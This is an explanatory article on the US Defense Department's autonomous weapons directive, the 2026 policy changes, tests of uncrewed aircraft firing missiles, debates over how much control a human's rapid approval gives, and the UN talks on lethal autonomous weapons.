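The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Homing missiles such as the Sidewinder and the AIM-120 are semi-autonomous, even if their seekers lock on after launch. When they do, crews must follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

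The class of such a missile therefore depends partly on how crews use it. Suppose a seeker with a view 10 degrees wide switches on 10 kilometres from its target. At that distance its view is about 1.7 kilometres across, and a friendly jet flying at 250 metres a second could get from the edge to the centre in 3.5 seconds. Even if the pilot selected the right target, they may have no control over what the seeker detects first.

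| Weapon | Who selects the target | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided missile that an operator steers with the laser | Operator | Not covered | No |
| Sidewinder fired at a chosen aircraft | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's defences stopping a sudden missile attack while the crew watches | System | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Uncrewed fighter hunting enemy aircraft while an operator watches | System | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
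| Uncrewed fighter hunting enemy aircraft with nobody watching | System | Autonomous | Yes |

In a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected countermeasures requires another review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review requirement for an urgent military need.

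The exemption for supervised defences covers weapons that fire on objects, not people, to protect a base, ship or aircraft that has little time to respond or faces many attackers at once. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption is reasonable because people may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles. But a returning aircraft can be mistaken for a missile in these conditions, as the Tornado was in 2003, so the exemption removes a layer of checking where misidentification is a known danger. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

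Outsiders can't easily tell how the reviews work in practice. In 2023, the Pentagon declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but it also found no official denial.

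### The rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Horowitz previously ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive.

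The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved the new guide in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes AI starting actions while people monitor it, which would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be true, since the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present.

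Congress may write firmer rules into law. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. The bill would also define what human judgment requires, including supervision, a way to stop an attack, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. A new database would collect failures and near misses, which official tallies of successes leave out. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had very little time left to agree on a final bill.

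### Uncrewed aircraft that fire missiles

An uncrewed jet can fire an air-to-air missile while people still choose the target and approve the attack. In December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a Boeing aircraft developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, destroyed a target drone over Australia with an AIM-120. According to Boeing, a crewed Super Hornet found and tracked the drone and shared the data, the MQ-28 moved into position, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot.

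A few days earlier, Turkey's Bayraktar Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a Turkish radar-guided missile. Its maker, Baykar, said the aircraft's own radar detected and tracked the target. It is less clear how its operators on the ground shared the decision with the software. Both shots were at drones on a test range, so they show that an uncrewed aircraft can deliver a missile, but not that anyone could have told friend from enemy through its sensors.

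Attack drones that crash into their targets have gone further in combat. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence said Russia deployed it in February 2025. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields that June, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could finish the attack if they lost contact. The maker of the American Altius drone said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision, even though the drone could carry out the whole mission by itself. Equipment with similar abilities can therefore fall into different classes, depending on what its users allow it to do.

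### Approval within seconds

The MQ-28's operator approved a shot at a known target on a range. In combat, an operator might have to approve one within seconds of seeing a label. Critics can argue that such approval is not real control:

1. A person controls a shot only if they would probably have refused it had the target been a friend.
2. To refuse for that reason, the person needs some evidence about the target besides the machine's label, and time to weigh it.
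3. A person with only a few seconds has neither.
4. They would therefore approve the shot whether the label was right or wrong.
5. In effect, the machine has chosen the target, and the person takes the blame without having had control.

The opening premise sets a high standard, and a defender of quick approval could object that anyone free to refuse has control, whatever their reasons. That freedom may be enough to hold the person responsible, but it would not protect a friendly crew, and protecting them is the main practical reason for requiring approval.

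The claim about time is weaker. The time before a cue can also matter. A pilot who has followed an aircraft for five minutes, and heard from a controller that it took off from an enemy airfield, already has independent evidence when the cue appears. But the F-15 pilots in 1994 had eight minutes and still shot down two friendly helicopters. The West Point cadets had at most 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, yet they seldom followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds. They were not under fire, but their results suggest that a few seconds can be enough for a simple check.

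A frequently cited example of rushed approval is also doubtful. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to generate lists of suspected combatants, said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the commanders' earlier decision about that level mattered more than any decision an operator made about a name on the list.

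Testers can therefore measure whether approval gives control in each system. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. An operator who rejects 60 percent of the wrong proposals and 5 percent of the right ones prevents 30 mistaken attacks. One who rejects 5 percent of both prevents only two or three, while rejecting just as many right proposals. In both cases, the log records human approval for every attack carried out. The critics' argument applies to the second operator but not the first, and testers can distinguish the two only by including wrong proposals in the test.

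### Limits set in advance

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people don't need to judge each shot if they have already limited where, when and at what the weapon may fire. Suppose friendly aircraft stray into a block of airspace once every 50 hours on average, and a weapon there would wrongly attack 5 percent of them. The chance that it attacks a friendly aircraft is about 1 in 2,000 if commanders activate it for 30 minutes, and about 1 in 100 if they leave it on for 10 hours. The shorter time limit reduces the risk by a factor of 20, even though the weapon is no better at recognising aircraft.

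This is a strong reply, and air forces have long relied on the same idea when they reserve airspace for ground-based missiles. But each kind of limit depends on something that can fail. A limit on target type works only if the software recognises the type. In 2003 the Patriot's software put a Tornado in a category that the Patriot crew was allowed to attack. Limits on area and time depend on accurate information about friendly aircraft. The F-15 pilots in 1994 relied on a rule that no allied aircraft would enter the zone before them, and the Gettysburg's crew thought the carrier's jets had already landed. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. That person can't correct a mistake in the plan after the weapon has left.

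Targets can also move after a commander orders an attack. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive counts a particular formation, but not a general type of tank, as a specific target group, and it doesn't explain whether the drones may hunt for the scattered tanks one by one. Just Security says that doing so would arguably break the link with the commander's original judgment, and that it would be unclear whether the commander was responsible for an unlawful attack.

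Aircraft make the problem much worse because they move faster. In 20 minutes, a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can cover 10 kilometres, while a jet flying at 250 metres a second can cover 300 kilometres. A decision about a particular group of aircraft therefore goes out of date within a minute or two unless a sensor keeps tracking them. Limits set in advance suit fixed targets and airspace that friendly aircraft have no reason to enter. In a crowded sky, these limits would have to be so tight that the weapon would seldom fire.

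The directive's requirement to stop or ask for further input partly closes this gap. A weapon that has lost its assigned group could return the decision to an operator, or break off the attack if jamming has cut the link. The enemy could then save itself by scattering or jamming the link, so commanders would face pressure to relax the rule in the situations where they wanted an autonomous weapon.

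### The UN talks

Governments are discussing whether to turn such limits into international law. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after a review conference in Geneva, the treaty's members agreed to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be binding.

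This mandate is firmer than the one from the previous review conference, in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reported that members agreed then only to consider proposals and possible measures over 10 days of meetings in 2022. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called the new outcome a missed opportunity. The Committee wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, states would have to decide whether a weapon that attacks crewed aircraft is targeting people or machines.

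Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A month earlier, a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution in which, by the Red Cross's count, 163 states called for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a binding text in 2028. Until states agree on new rules, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. They require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, but they don't set a minimum time for a person to approve a shot.
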